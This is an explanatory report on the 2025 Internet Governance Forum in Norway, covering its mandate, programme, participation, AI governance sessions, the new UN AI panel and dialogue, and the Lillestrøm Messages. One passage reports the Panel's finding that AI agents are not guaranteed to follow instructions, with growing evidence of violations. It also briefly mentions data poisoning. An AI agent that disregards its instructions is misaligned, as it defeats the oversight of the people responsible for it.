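# The 2025 Internet Governance Forum in Lillestrøm, Norway: AI governance and the WSIS+20 review

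## What the forum is and how the 2025 meeting was put together

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting at which governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and engineers discuss public policy for the internet. It cannot make binding rules. Its 20th meeting took place from 23 to 27 June 2025 in Lillestrøm, a town near Oslo in Norway, with more participants online than in person. Two of the main subjects were artificial intelligence (AI) and the forum's own survival. The forum's ten-year mandate ran out that year, and the UN General Assembly had to decide in December whether the meetings would continue.

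### Why the UN created a forum that decides nothing

The IGF grew out of a dispute over who should run the internet's addressing system. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them, and in the early 2000s the US government had final authority over it. Other governments objected, and the dispute peaked at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005 (dates from ICANN's *WSIS and IGF*).

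Leaders in Geneva held "differing views" on whether the existing institutions were suitable, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), according to the group's later account. The WGIG met four times between November 2004 and June 2005. According to a United Nations press release on its report, the group found a "vacuum" because there was no global forum where all the interested parties could discuss internet policy. The group proposed creating one. It could not agree on who should oversee the internet, so it set out four competing models.

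In Tunis, governments accepted the forum and left oversight of the internet's addressing system unchanged. Das Gupta (2005), in *Net WSIS outcome*, reported that US negotiators had secured their deal on 15 November, the day before the summit opened, and that the United States stayed in charge of the system. In *The WSIS Deal*, published by CircleID, Michael Geist, a law professor who was in Tunis, attributed this to American bargaining strength, since nobody could change the arrangement without US consent or credibly threaten to build a rival system. The forum gave the other side a place to continue the argument, and Geist wrote that delegates had found a "diplomatic way to leave this issue for a future fight".

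The forum still operates under the text that states agreed there, the Tunis Agenda. In it, WSIS defined internet governance broadly as the work of governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles", to develop and apply shared principles, rules and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. Paragraph 72 gives the IGF twelve tasks. Most are forms of discussion, such as debating policy issues and exchanging good practice, but one allows the forum to "make recommendations" where appropriate. Under paragraph 77, the forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing body and takes no part in running the internet day to day.

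Paragraph 73 describes the forum as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder", terms usually associated with opposing camps. In a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society, engineers and academics take part alongside governments. The forum is open to everyone, and the speakers at the opening in Lillestrøm included the president of Mauritius, the head of ICANN, a senior lawyer from TikTok and an advocate from the campaign group IT for Change (IGF, 2025). In a multilateral process, only states negotiate and decide, and only they can renew the forum's mandate. Member states adopted the 2015 renewal in the General Assembly without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Outcome Document of the High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly* (2015).

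The Tunis Agenda also promised "enhanced cooperation", a way for governments to act "on an equal footing" on international internet policy. States have disagreed ever since about what that requires.

### Who runs it, and on whose authority

The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) administers the IGF's secretariat. According to Digital Watch's *IGF established*, the secretariat works from the UN's Geneva office, prepares the annual meeting, and coordinates the groups that stay active between meetings. Its funding comes from outside the UN's regular budget, according to the IGF Secretariat's *Engaging in IGF 2024* (2024).

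The Secretary-General appoints two further bodies. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) plans the programme, choosing the themes and selecting the workshops. The Leadership Panel, a 15-member body dating from 2022, works on the forum's strategy and visibility. In 2025 its chair was Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, and its vice-chair was the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

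All of them worked under a fixed-term mandate. On 16 December 2015 the General Assembly passed resolution 70/125, which extended the mandate in paragraphs 72 to 78 of the Tunis Agenda for ten years. States attached conditions to the extension, and a United Nations account of the debate mentions progress on working methods and on participation from developing countries. Digital Watch (2021) described the extension as part of a compromise and reported that negotiations on internet governance ran until the early morning, as they had in Tunis, without ending the split between the intergovernmental and multistakeholder approaches.

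Those ten years ended in December 2025, when the Assembly was also due to conclude its 20-year review of the summit, known as WSIS+20. Renewal was not automatic. The Assembly later made the forum permanent, but that outcome was still uncertain when the forum met in Lillestrøm in June.

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation. At the opening in Lillestrøm, Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the audience that the Compact recognised the IGF as "the primary multistakeholder platform" for internet governance, according to the IGF (2025) transcript. He then turned to two new UN bodies for AI, an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which diplomats in New York were still negotiating. The UN had thus recently endorsed the forum's role in internet policy but was setting up separate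 bodies for AI, which the forum also wanted to discuss.

### Six months to build a programme

The previous meeting, in Riyadh, ended on 19 December 2024, which left about six months to prepare. At the opening, Li Junhua, the head of UN DESA, thanked Norway for organising the forum in "record time".

Guterres responded to the short timetable by changing the make-up of the MAG. For 2025 he appointed 40 people, all of them former MAG members or veterans of the WGIG of 2004 and 2005. The official reasons were continuity, institutional memory and "strategic foresight" in a year when the forum's future was under review. Carol Roach of the Bahamas stayed on as chair. The IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) adds that the group reached gender parity and that a guidance note explained the exception to would-be nominees. Appointing veterans seems a sensible response to the deadline,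 but it kept anyone without earlier service out of the group that picked the programme, in a year when the forum was making the case for its own openness.

The MAG held its first planning meeting online from 5 to 7 February and its second in Geneva and online from 14 to 16 April. After a public call for issues, it chose four themes: cooperation on digital policy, online trust and resilience, responsible and sustainable innovation, and universal access and digital rights.

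Anyone who wanted to hold a session had to propose it under one of these headings, and the forum received more than 730 proposals. Competition was stiffest for workshops. BTW Media's *Lillestrøm's remote majority and the persistence of agenda power* counts 400 workshop proposals for 51 places, or about eight proposals per place. MAG members divided into groups and scored each proposal on its topic, content, policy questions, plans for involving the audience, and diversity. The secretariat then compiled the average scores, and the MAG made the final choice, aiming for balance between the themes.

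The programme was smaller than the one in Riyadh. The organisers cut the number of parallel tracks from eleven to eight, and the IGF's *Report on the Implementation of the Outcomes of the World Summit* (2025) gives a sharper thematic focus as the reason. The table compares the two programmes, using the IGF's statistics for Lillestrøm and Riyadh.

| Session type | What it is | Lillestrøm 2025 | Riyadh 2024 |
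|---|---|---|---|
| Open forums | Sessions by governments and global organisations | 54 | 45 |
| Workshops | Sessions that anyone may propose and the MAG selects | 52 | 91 |
| Lightning talks | Short prepared presentations | 35 | 46 |
| Pre-events | Sessions on the day before the official programme | 34 | 51 |
| Networking sessions | Gatherings by interest or region | 10 | 11 |
| Main sessions | MAG sessions on priority issues, plus those of year-round working groups | 9 | 8 |
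| Launches and awards | Presentations of research and books | 9 | 11 |
| Parliamentary track | Sessions for legislators | 6 | 9 |
| High-level sessions | Sessions by the host country and the UN | 5 | 5 |
| Dynamic coalition sessions | Sessions by volunteer groups on single issues | 4 | 15 |
| Other listed sessions | Ceremonies, youth, business, judiciary and similar | 14 | 14 |
| Official total | | 262 | 307 |

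The Riyadh figure for main sessions includes four working-group sessions that the IGF listed separately that year. The 2025 counts by session type add up to 232, 30 fewer than the official total, and the IGF does not explain the difference.

Most of the sessions cut were workshops. Riyadh had two workshops for every open forum, while Lillestrøm had slightly more open forums than workshops. Anyone can propose a workshop, but only governments and organisations with an international reach can hold an open forum, so the smaller programme affected the wider community more than established institutions. The drop in dynamic coalition sessions was less severe than it appears, because the coalitions pooled their efforts into four joint sessions and also ran a main session.

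### Who took part, and what the numbers can show

In Lillestrøm 3,435 people collected a badge, fewer than half of the 7,343 who did in Riyadh. Online participation rose from over 2,800 to over 6,000. The IGF's combined total of "over 9,435" is too precise, since it adds an exact count of badges to a round number. The secretariat later wrote of "record participation of over 9,000 stakeholders", but its own total for Riyadh was higher, at over 10,143.

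Civil society was the largest group, at 32% of participants, according to the IGF's summary. A chart on the forum's statistics page gives the same figure, with government at 27%, but the text of that page and the later progress report both put government first, at 35%, with civil society at 34%. The IGF does not explain the difference. The chart's figures are probably better for comparisons with 2024, because only they match the changes the IGF reports, such as a fall of 21 percentage points for government and a rise of 8 for the technical community.

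Both sets of figures show the same shift from Riyadh, where government had 48% of participants and civil society had 11% or 12%, depending on the page. Civil society's increase in Lillestrøm was largely a return to normal, since its share had been 35% in Poland in 2021 and 32% in Ethiopia in 2022.

Much of the change follows from the venue. According to the chart, Asia-Pacific participants fell from 50% of the total in Riyadh to 16% in Lillestrøm, while the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes North America, rose from 16% to 50%. Norway had the most participants, both on site and online, and more than 70% of all participants came from developed countries. To try to offset this, the organisers paid for about 130 people from developing countries to travel. An estimated 1,700 people also followed the meeting from 33 remote hubs, most of them in Africa.

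These are counts of people who turned up or logged in. They do not show who spoke, who got a question answered from a remote connection, or how many people appear in both columns. The number of registrations is also uncertain: the statistics page lists 8,833 and the progress report over 11,000. A large online audience does not amount to influence over the agenda. BTW Media points out that the forum does not vote on its themes or sessions, and that the MAG had fixed the programme by April, before most online participants joined. The figures are good evidence that the meeting was easy to join, but records of who submitted proposals and who won a slot would be more useful for judging the claim that the "global community" shaped it.

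### What Norway wanted

Norway's leaders presented the meeting as a defence of an open internet. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister, called the internet "a global public good" in his video message and said it should be governed "not by the few, but by all". Karianne Tung, the minister of digitalisation, linked the event to democracy, transparency and human rights, online and offline.

As host, Norway had some control over the programme. It ran its own sessions the day before the official programme, on protecting infrastructure, sustainable digital growth, free news media, digital inclusion and the responsible use of AI. It also worked with UN DESA to organise the high-level sessions, on subjects including child safety, digital public goods, AI and the future of work, and the WSIS+20 review.

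Norway, the host, wanted the WSIS+20 review to strengthen the IGF. In her foreword to the IGF's summary, Tung described the review as an opportunity to strengthen the forum's impact and expand its reach. Her closing statement, which the United Nations (2025) published on the last day, went further and called for a "continued, permanent, and strengthened IGF mandate", which is more than another ten-year extension like the one in 2015 would have provided.

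## What the sessions on AI governance discussed and produced

On 26 August 2025, two months after the Lillestrøm meeting, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which Guterres had mentioned at the opening. Like the IGF, the Dialogue meets once a year, admits companies and civil society as well as governments, and cannot make rules. The organizers of AI sessions in Lillestrøm therefore had to explain what the IGF could add.

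### The two bodies the UN was setting up

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Panel assesses research and issues one main report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe the evidence but not tell governments how to act on it. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.

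The Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York. Ministers and ambassadors hold a governmental segment, the Panel presents its report, and everyone joins thematic discussions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel has a remit to cover military uses of AI.

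Negotiators reduced their ambitions for the Dialogue after the Lillestrøm meeting. The United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 24 June, provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance after the first two Dialogues. The final text has no such resolution. Instead, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas.

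The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities. The Panel presented a preliminary report published five days earlier. The Panel's co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who was vice-chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel in 2025. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) cites the report's estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%.

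The co-chairs of the Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. AI could help development if countries weigh its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills need investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Few governments would dispute these points. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), New York University's Center on International Cooperation argues that including every country, the Dialogue's main strength, makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder.

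### A policy network makes the case for itself

The IGF's own Policy Network on AI (PNAI) held its main session, "Global AI Governance: Reimagining IGF's Role & Impact", on 25 June. PNAI is an open group of volunteers that works between the annual meetings, mostly online. It began in 2023, after participants at the 2022 forum in Addis Ababa suggested such a network. Its organisers asked the panel what "unique value" the IGF and PNAI could bring to global AI governance, and how to measure whether a discussion of AI was inclusive.

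Most of the panel's answers concerned inequality. *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance*, by PNAI's rapporteurs (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025), records warnings of a growing "intelligence divide" from Shuyan Wu of the China Mobile Research Institute and Mario Nobile, head of Italy's digital agency. William Bird of Media Monitoring Africa argued that unregulated markets reproduce online harms and deepen old inequalities. Participants objected that companies train models on data from underrepresented regions, host them elsewhere and share few of the benefits. One person from South Africa asked whether AI was creating a form of digital apartheid.

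Paloma Lara-Castro of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, presented research on governments' use of AI. She said Latin American states often use it in public services without transparency, human rights assessments or public participation, and hand sensitive decisions to unregulated contractors. Several speakers wanted mandatory assessments of AI's effects on rights. Ivana Bartoletti, who oversees privacy and AI governance at the technology company Wipro, preferred to start from existing law on privacy, human rights and discrimination. Nobile proposed combining regulatory mechanisms. Audience members suggested a "digital development tax", African-led data infrastructure and regional virtual laboratories for training people in AI.

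The rapporteurs concluded that trust had to come from enforcement, inclusion and redress, "not voluntary compliance". That conclusion is awkward for the IGF, which cannot enforce anything, so the case for PNAI depended on its usefulness in carrying local experience to the institutions with power. The rapporteurs wrote that participants "widely supported" the IGF and PNAI in that role. This is weak evidence of wider demand, because PNAI convened the session, wrote the report and was itself the subject of the question, and the only poll the rapporteurs reproduced was a word cloud of one-word answers about its future.

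The session contributed to the *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025), which the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) finalised in November. PNAI also drew on a webinar in early June, an anonymous online survey that ran from June to September, and its monthly meetings, and it invited the wider IGF community to comment on a draft. PNAI had set out to advise on how the IGF could increase its impact on AI governance, but it narrowed the question over the year, and the brief is mainly about how PNAI itself should develop.

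The brief's main recommendation is that the IGF make the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) a permanent, year-round AI policy track with consistent resources. At the time, PNAI depended on one-year mandates, which had been renewed twice, and had no dedicated budget for carrying out its proposals. According to a footnote, publishing recommendations is how the network can "make the case for resources or permanency".

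PNAI also wanted to become a "sounding board" where officials could test early ideas before turning them into international rules. To link local experience with global talks, it proposed appointing two leads for each region in 2026, publishing a list of members available as speakers, and writing a short guide to including underrepresented groups. It also proposed ways to make itself more accountable, such as publishing yearly data on who contributes, so that no region or interest group could come to dominate unnoticed. The volunteers would have struggled to do all this without money or staff, and they were wary of becoming a "bureaucratic coordination layer".

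In early 2025, the network answered a UN consultation on the Panel and the Dialogue. The table compares its proposals with the General Assembly's decisions, which is a better test of the network's influence.

| Question | What PNAI proposed | What the General Assembly decided |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the Panel? | An independent multistakeholder committee evaluates candidates and advises the Secretary-General | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them |
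| How long do members serve? | Three years, with about a third rotating each year | Three years |
| Must they disclose conflicts of interest? | Yes | Yes, at nomination and throughout the term |
| Who comments on the Panel's work? | Anyone, before the Panel adopts a report | Member states, in up to two exchanges a year with the co-chairs |
| When does the Dialogue meet? | Each year, possibly aligned with the IGF | Each year, beside a UN AI summit in 2026 and a UN science forum in 2027 |
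| Who chooses its topics? | Stakeholders propose issues through an open call | The two co-chairs |
| What does it produce? | Possibly papers recommending a minimum framework for AI governance, plus messages or summaries | A co-chairs' summary, with talks on common understandings after the second meeting |

States and PNAI agreed on routine matters such as the length of terms, on which many others probably made the same suggestions. States did not adopt the proposals that would have given the IGF or non-governmental groups a formal role. PNAI continued to seek a role, offering in its autumn comments on the draft outcome of the WSIS+20 review to serve as a hub for the UN's research and training on AI.

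### The Freedom Online Coalition's statement

Also on 25 June, the Freedom Online Coalition launched a joint statement on AI and human rights at a session called Open Forum 75. The coalition is a group of governments, formed in 2011, that promotes human rights online. Germany, the Netherlands and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), a legal advocacy group, had led the drafting. The text was finished before the session, so the panel's job was to explain and defend it.

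The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) updated a position that the Coalition had taken five years earlier. The *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), issued when the Coalition had 32 member countries, acknowledged early on that AI offered "unprecedented opportunities for human development and innovation". The 2025 statement moves quickly to abuses. Its signatories write that people now use AI systematically to suppress dissent, manipulate public debate and carry out unlawful surveillance, and that some governments and police forces have built such practices into their systems. The signatories could also point to agreements that did not exist in 2020, above all the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can join.

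The statement is not binding, and its commitments vary in strength. One of the firmest is a call not to build, use or export any AI system that people could foreseeably use to violate human rights. The signatories also want human oversight, independent evaluation and a way to seek redress when AI is used in high-risk settings. They say companies should check for human rights risks throughout a system's life and show that they can reverse or deactivate it if unforeseen harm occurs, but governments need only require this "where appropriate". The signatories promise to "explore" coordinated reporting of AI misuse and legal frameworks for remedies. They also ask for human rights to be part of the mandates and work of both UN bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue.

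At the launch, Ernst Noorman, the Dutch cyber ambassador, cited his own country as a warning. He said that a biased system for detecting welfare fraud had caused one of the Netherlands' worst domestic human rights failures, and that the government now keeps a public register of more than a thousand algorithms. He rejected the argument that such safeguards hold back innovation. Erica Moret of Microsoft described the company's internal rules and the checks it makes before entering high-risk markets, according to the captioning in the Internet Governance Forum's *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025).

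Divine Selase Agbeti, head of Ghana's Cyber Security Authority, agreed that arbitrary surveillance was among the most urgent risks. But he also said that Ghanaians had used AI to spread lies about the government and to create cryptocurrency pages in the president's name, and that the Coalition should promote responsible use by citizens before pressing governments to let them use AI freely. That order of priorities fits poorly with the statement, which is mainly about restraining states and companies. A government that wants to silence its critics could make the same argument, although the fraud he described is a real problem.

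When an online participant asked which global frameworks bind states, the panelists gave different answers. Maria Adebahr, Germany's cyber ambassador, recommended the Council of Europe convention but also defended the UN route. Without it, she said, more than a hundred countries would be excluded from every important discussion of AI. Noorman thought a binding framework for the whole UN would be very difficult to achieve. He preferred to start with smaller coalitions and let good laws spread, as happened with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which countries in Africa and the Pacific later joined. He hoped other countries would copy the European Union's AI Act as they had its privacy law. The two approaches can coexist, but only the UN route gives countries outside the first coalition a say before the rules are written.

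An audience member who works with civil society and technology companies in Asia asked how Microsoft could protect users while supplying governments that have repressive laws, and what the Coalition could do beyond issuing statements. Moret said that the company limits services such as facial recognition where misuse is likely, and Noorman said that he raises internet shutdowns with governments privately. Outsiders cannot easily check either answer. Carlos Vera of Ecuador's national IGF wanted people outside the Coalition to be able to comment on the statement and sign it. The moderator, Zach Lampell of ICNL, promised to raise this with the drafting group the next day. Some civil society advisers had helped draft the statement, but only governments could endorse it, even though the session's title included the phrase "multistakeholder action".

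Noorman announced 21 endorsements at the launch. The official list later grew to 24 of the Coalition's more than 40 members, plus Taiwan as an observer. ICNL's *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* also gives 24. Norway, the forum's host, is not on the list, and neither are the United States or Ghana, although Ghana's Agbeti spoke at the launch. The Coalition does not explain these absences, which need not mean that the governments objected. Most signatories are European. The others include Canada and four Latin American countries, but no African state signed.

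### Rights, capacity and sovereignty

The programme in Lillestrøm also included a session on international AI cooperation hosted by the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's internet regulator, and a panel on global cooperation and local needs moderated by UNESCO and the German development agency GIZ. At the Geneva Dialogue a year later, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance and put capacity building at the centre, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue on* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides.

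The Coalition addressed the same meeting with a joint statement based on human rights law. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* lists unlawful surveillance and censorship among the Coalition's concerns, and independent scrutiny of AI systems among its demands. Both sides want developing countries to have more influence and better access to AI, but they differ over what should limit how governments use it. Jia's remarks, as Xinhua reported them, were about protecting states from outside pressure, whereas the Coalition also wants to protect people from their own governments.

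They also differ over institutions. The Coalition asked the Dialogue to connect existing processes, including the IGF, instead of creating parallel ones, which was close to what PNAI had wanted. China's priority is the UN as a main channel, so the IGF, where governments have no special status, is a less obvious place for it to settle issues.

### Little on controlling advanced AI

Neither PNAI nor the Coalition gave much attention to whether people can keep control of highly capable AI systems. The rapporteurs' account of the PNAI session does not mention testing advanced models or loss of control. When PNAI asked its members for future topics, they proposed eleven, including education, health, climate, quantum computing and youth leadership. None was the safety of advanced AI, although the brief mentions AI safety in passing as a shared concern. The nearest topic was cybersecurity, which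 covers attacks such as data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. The closest provision in the Coalition's statement is the one on deactivating systems.

PNAI exists largely to bring in people whom other AI talks leave out, and its focus reflected the more immediate problems many of them face. But the Panel's scientists gave the issue far more weight in July 2026. According to UN News, they reported that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, that evidence of violations is growing, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

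Governments heard this in Geneva, but none of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence deals specifically with keeping control of such systems. The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will choose the main topics.

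## How the Lillestrøm Messages were made and what they say

The meeting's main written output was the Lillestrøm Messages, 88 short paragraphs on internet and digital policy for decision-makers. The IGF secretariat compiled them from the week's sessions. Nobody negotiated the text or voted on it, so it shows what session organisers wanted to pass on, which may differ from what most participants believed.

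### How the secretariat compiled the text

The organisers of each session chose its main takeaways and calls to action. The secretariat selected and edited these, drew on reports from national, regional and youth forums, and grouped the results under the meeting's four themes. It published a draft on 27 June, the closing day, and accepted comments until 14 July. The final version became part of the IGF's summary report. The Internet Governance Forum (2025) calls the Messages the "primary outcome" of the meeting and offers them in the UN's six official languages.

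The draft of the Internet Governance Forum's *Lillestrøm IGF Messages* (2025) gives its source as "over 150 sessions", while the final version gives 262. Late reports may explain part of the rise, since organisers had until 6 July to submit theirs. But 262 is also the official total for the whole programme, including ceremonies and networking sessions. These are unlikely to have all supplied a policy takeaway, so the figure probably reflects the size of the meeting better than the number of sessions that contributed to the text.

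Between the two versions the secretariat added five messages, dropped two and reworded many others. The table shows the main changes of substance.

| Subject | Draft of 27 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Internet outages in war zones | Explore the possibility of a multistakeholder response mechanism | Establishing such a mechanism should allow an effective response |
| Disinformation | Steer people towards reliable, science-based content | Also give researchers access to large platforms' algorithms and content flows |
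| Encryption | No message | Test solutions that allow both strong encryption and lawful access |
| Large technology companies | No message on deregulation | A shift away from deregulation and corporate consolidation "may be necessary" |
| Technical standards | No message | Bring in civil society and human rights law at every stage |
| People without internet access | 98% live in areas with mobile coverage | No percentage |
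| Funding for access | More transparency among aid agencies, companies and philanthropists | No message |

The final text is somewhat firmer about regulating companies. The passages on AI hardly changed, apart from a new sentence warning that AI-generated answers are often detached from their original sources, which makes it hard to tell which sources are reliable.

The secretariat does not explain in either version how it chose among the takeaways or whose comments it accepted. The messages do not name speakers or sessions, and a single link leads to all the session reports. The messages also carry a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily those of the UN Secretariat. Readers therefore cannot tell how many people supported a given sentence, and no government has to defend any of the messages.

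The Messages also omit details from the session reports. In the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Reports* (2025), the organisers of a session on internet access in conflicts described deliberate blackouts and bans on repairs that had cut off more than two million people in Gaza. They also described attacks on cell towers and repair crews in Sudan, and sanctions that kept repair equipment out of Syria. The Messages on this subject name no country and refer to the "strong potential" and "significant limitations" of the multistakeholder community. The draft did not name the countries either, so the omission came before the public comments.

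### How a reunion became a message

One of the messages on AI governance can be traced to a 20th-anniversary discussion among former members of the WGIG, the group that had proposed the IGF, held the day before the official programme. William Drake of Columbia University organised it with Markus Kummer, who had run the group's secretariat. Drake also spoke on the panel and served as rapporteur.

Juan Fernandez, a former member, said the group collected everyone's opinions in a long background document and kept the main report for points on which members agreed, according to the captioning in the Internet Governance Forum's *Event #79 WGIG+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025). The members disagreed on oversight, so they narrowed the proposals to the four models in the report. Fernandez thought this method would suit current disputes, such as the one over data governance, because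 a group that fails to reach consensus can still produce something useful. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, another former member, argued that the principles behind the group's definition of internet governance applied equally to AI.

The resulting message credits the WGIG with showing the value of "real multistakeholder decision-making in the UN context". It proposes the group's model for subjects on which governments are "uncertain or deadlocked", and gives data and AI governance as examples. The wording did not change from the draft.

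This is a fair account of the proposal, but "decision-making" is too strong, because the WGIG gave advice and governments made the decisions in Tunis. Drake more accurately credits the group with "collaboration" in his session report in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Day 0 Event #79 WGIG+20* (2025).

The message also leaves out the speakers' criticism of the IGF. Avri Doria, a former member from the technical community, said people should stop pretending the forum was bottom-up, and complained of "an occasional consultation that you ignore". She remembered the WGIG's main writer, Frank March, revising paragraphs in the room while members argued with him. Now, she said, people put their comments "into a bucket somewhere". Vittorio Bertola of the software company Open-Xchange said the forum's broader aims had failed because nobody could restrain companies that were making money.

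Digital Watch's *WGIG reunion sparks calls for reform at IGF 2025 in Norway* (2025) covers these complaints at much greater length, including the charge that the IGF avoids surveillance, monopolies and platform accountability. Drake's report includes Bertola's concern about corporate power and the difficulty of discussing controversial subjects, but not Doria's attack on the consultations. The organisers' own report therefore left out some of the criticism, so the secretariat's editing does not explain all the omissions.

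### What the Messages say about AI

Roughly a quarter of the messages concern AI. The most specific request is that governments and industry require developers and deployers to measure and report the energy use, emissions and water impacts of AI systems, using sustainability standards, audits and disclosure rules that cover a system's whole life. A legislator could start drafting from this, although it includes no thresholds or dates.

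The Lillestrøm Messages describe the problems with AI content moderation more precisely than the remedies. Platforms have begun to use large language models to decide which posts to remove, and most adapt one of a small number of existing models. A choice made while training one model can therefore affect what people may post on many platforms, which concentrates power and can spread discrimination or censorship. The Messages call for investment in transparency tools and a role for users, civil society and underrepresented groups in early design and testing, but they do not suggest who should pay for this or what platforms should have to disclose.

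The messages on unequal access warn that the gap in AI between richer and poorer countries is widening, and recommend spending on training, infrastructure and local languages. They encourage smaller states and start-ups to compete through open-source tools and specialist knowledge. They also say large companies "should commit to genuine collaboration" with these states and start-ups by supporting open systems and AI that needs less computing power.

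The Lillestrøm Messages' main point about work is that policy as well as technology will determine what happens to jobs. They recommend transparency and fairness in the workplace, and digital training, especially for women, young people and workers in the informal economy. They do not propose specific labour laws or protections for people who lose their jobs.

The ethics messages list subjects for guidelines, including privacy, informed consent, bias and human oversight. One message is a call for AI standards to include suicide awareness and for users to control their own mental health data. This call is narrower and easier to act on than the statement that ethical guidelines are "paramount".

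Four further points deal with global cooperation on AI:

- Human rights should be at the core of AI governance, and AI should serve the UN's development goals.
- Civil society, independent experts and underrepresented communities should take part, so that "authoritarian or purely commercial interests" do not dominate.
- Global efforts should give priority to AI in local languages and to culturally relevant data.
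- Partnerships should improve digital skills and develop trustworthy systems.

These are mostly general aims. The reference to authoritarian interests is unusually blunt for a UN meeting and would very likely have been cut in a negotiation among all member states.

The Messages do not mention safety tests for the most advanced models, the possibility of people losing control of AI, or catastrophic risks. Human oversight appears only in the list of subjects for ethical guidelines. The AI sessions had given these matters little attention, so a summary of the sessions was unlikely to cover them.

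### The 2026 deadline for autonomous weapons

The only deadline in the Messages concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Messages note that the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a legally binding instrument to be negotiated by 2026, and add that discussions should not be "confined to closed, specialised forums".

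This message probably came from a session that the Austrian government organised, with Kleinwächter as moderator and rapporteur. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a call to conclude the negotiations by 2026, which is clearer than the wording in the Messages. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists Austria's ambassador, Stefan Pehringer, and Benjamin Tallis of the defence AI company Helsing among the speakers. The message praises the "vital role" of several initiatives, including UN resolutions led by Austria, but because it names no source, readers cannot see Austria's interest in that praise.

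States missed the deadline. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva that ran into overtime, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to begin the "elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thoni. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but every decision required consensus, and the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept limits. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to US and Russian opposition.

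The secretariat could include the call for a binding instrument in the Messages without asking the United States or Russia. In Geneva, both had to consent, which weakened the wording but committed the states that have the technology to at least begin work on an agreement.

### The forum's own future

Many of the Messages are about the IGF itself. They describe it as a "global public good" and urge governments, companies, engineers and civil society to support it. The Messages also warn against overlapping mandates within the UN and propose closer coordination with the WSIS Forum, a separate yearly UN meeting.

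One message lists six improvements: coordination with other digital forums, changes to procedures such as the work of the MAG, stronger funding, "a longer or permanent mandate", better circulation of results, and closer links with local and regional forums. The wording on the mandate was unchanged from the draft. It covers two different outcomes, since a longer mandate would still expire and require another renewal. Speakers at the WGIG reunion had argued for a permanent mandate. Drake said the forum might take on difficult subjects more readily if people "didn't fear it being snatched back".

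The Messages do not show how many participants preferred either option, or how high they ranked the forum among other priorities. Organisers of a session on the WSIS+20 review asked their audience which WSIS initiatives needed more support. Digital training received 41% of the answers and the IGF 8%, according to their report in the Internet Governance Forum's collection. The IGF's low share need not indicate hostility, because people may have thought the forum needed less help, but it is a useful check on a text in which the forum's supporters are so prominent. The organisers also recommended money from the UN's regular budget, a more specific request than the "more robust funding" in the Messages.

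### Legislators and young people write their own texts

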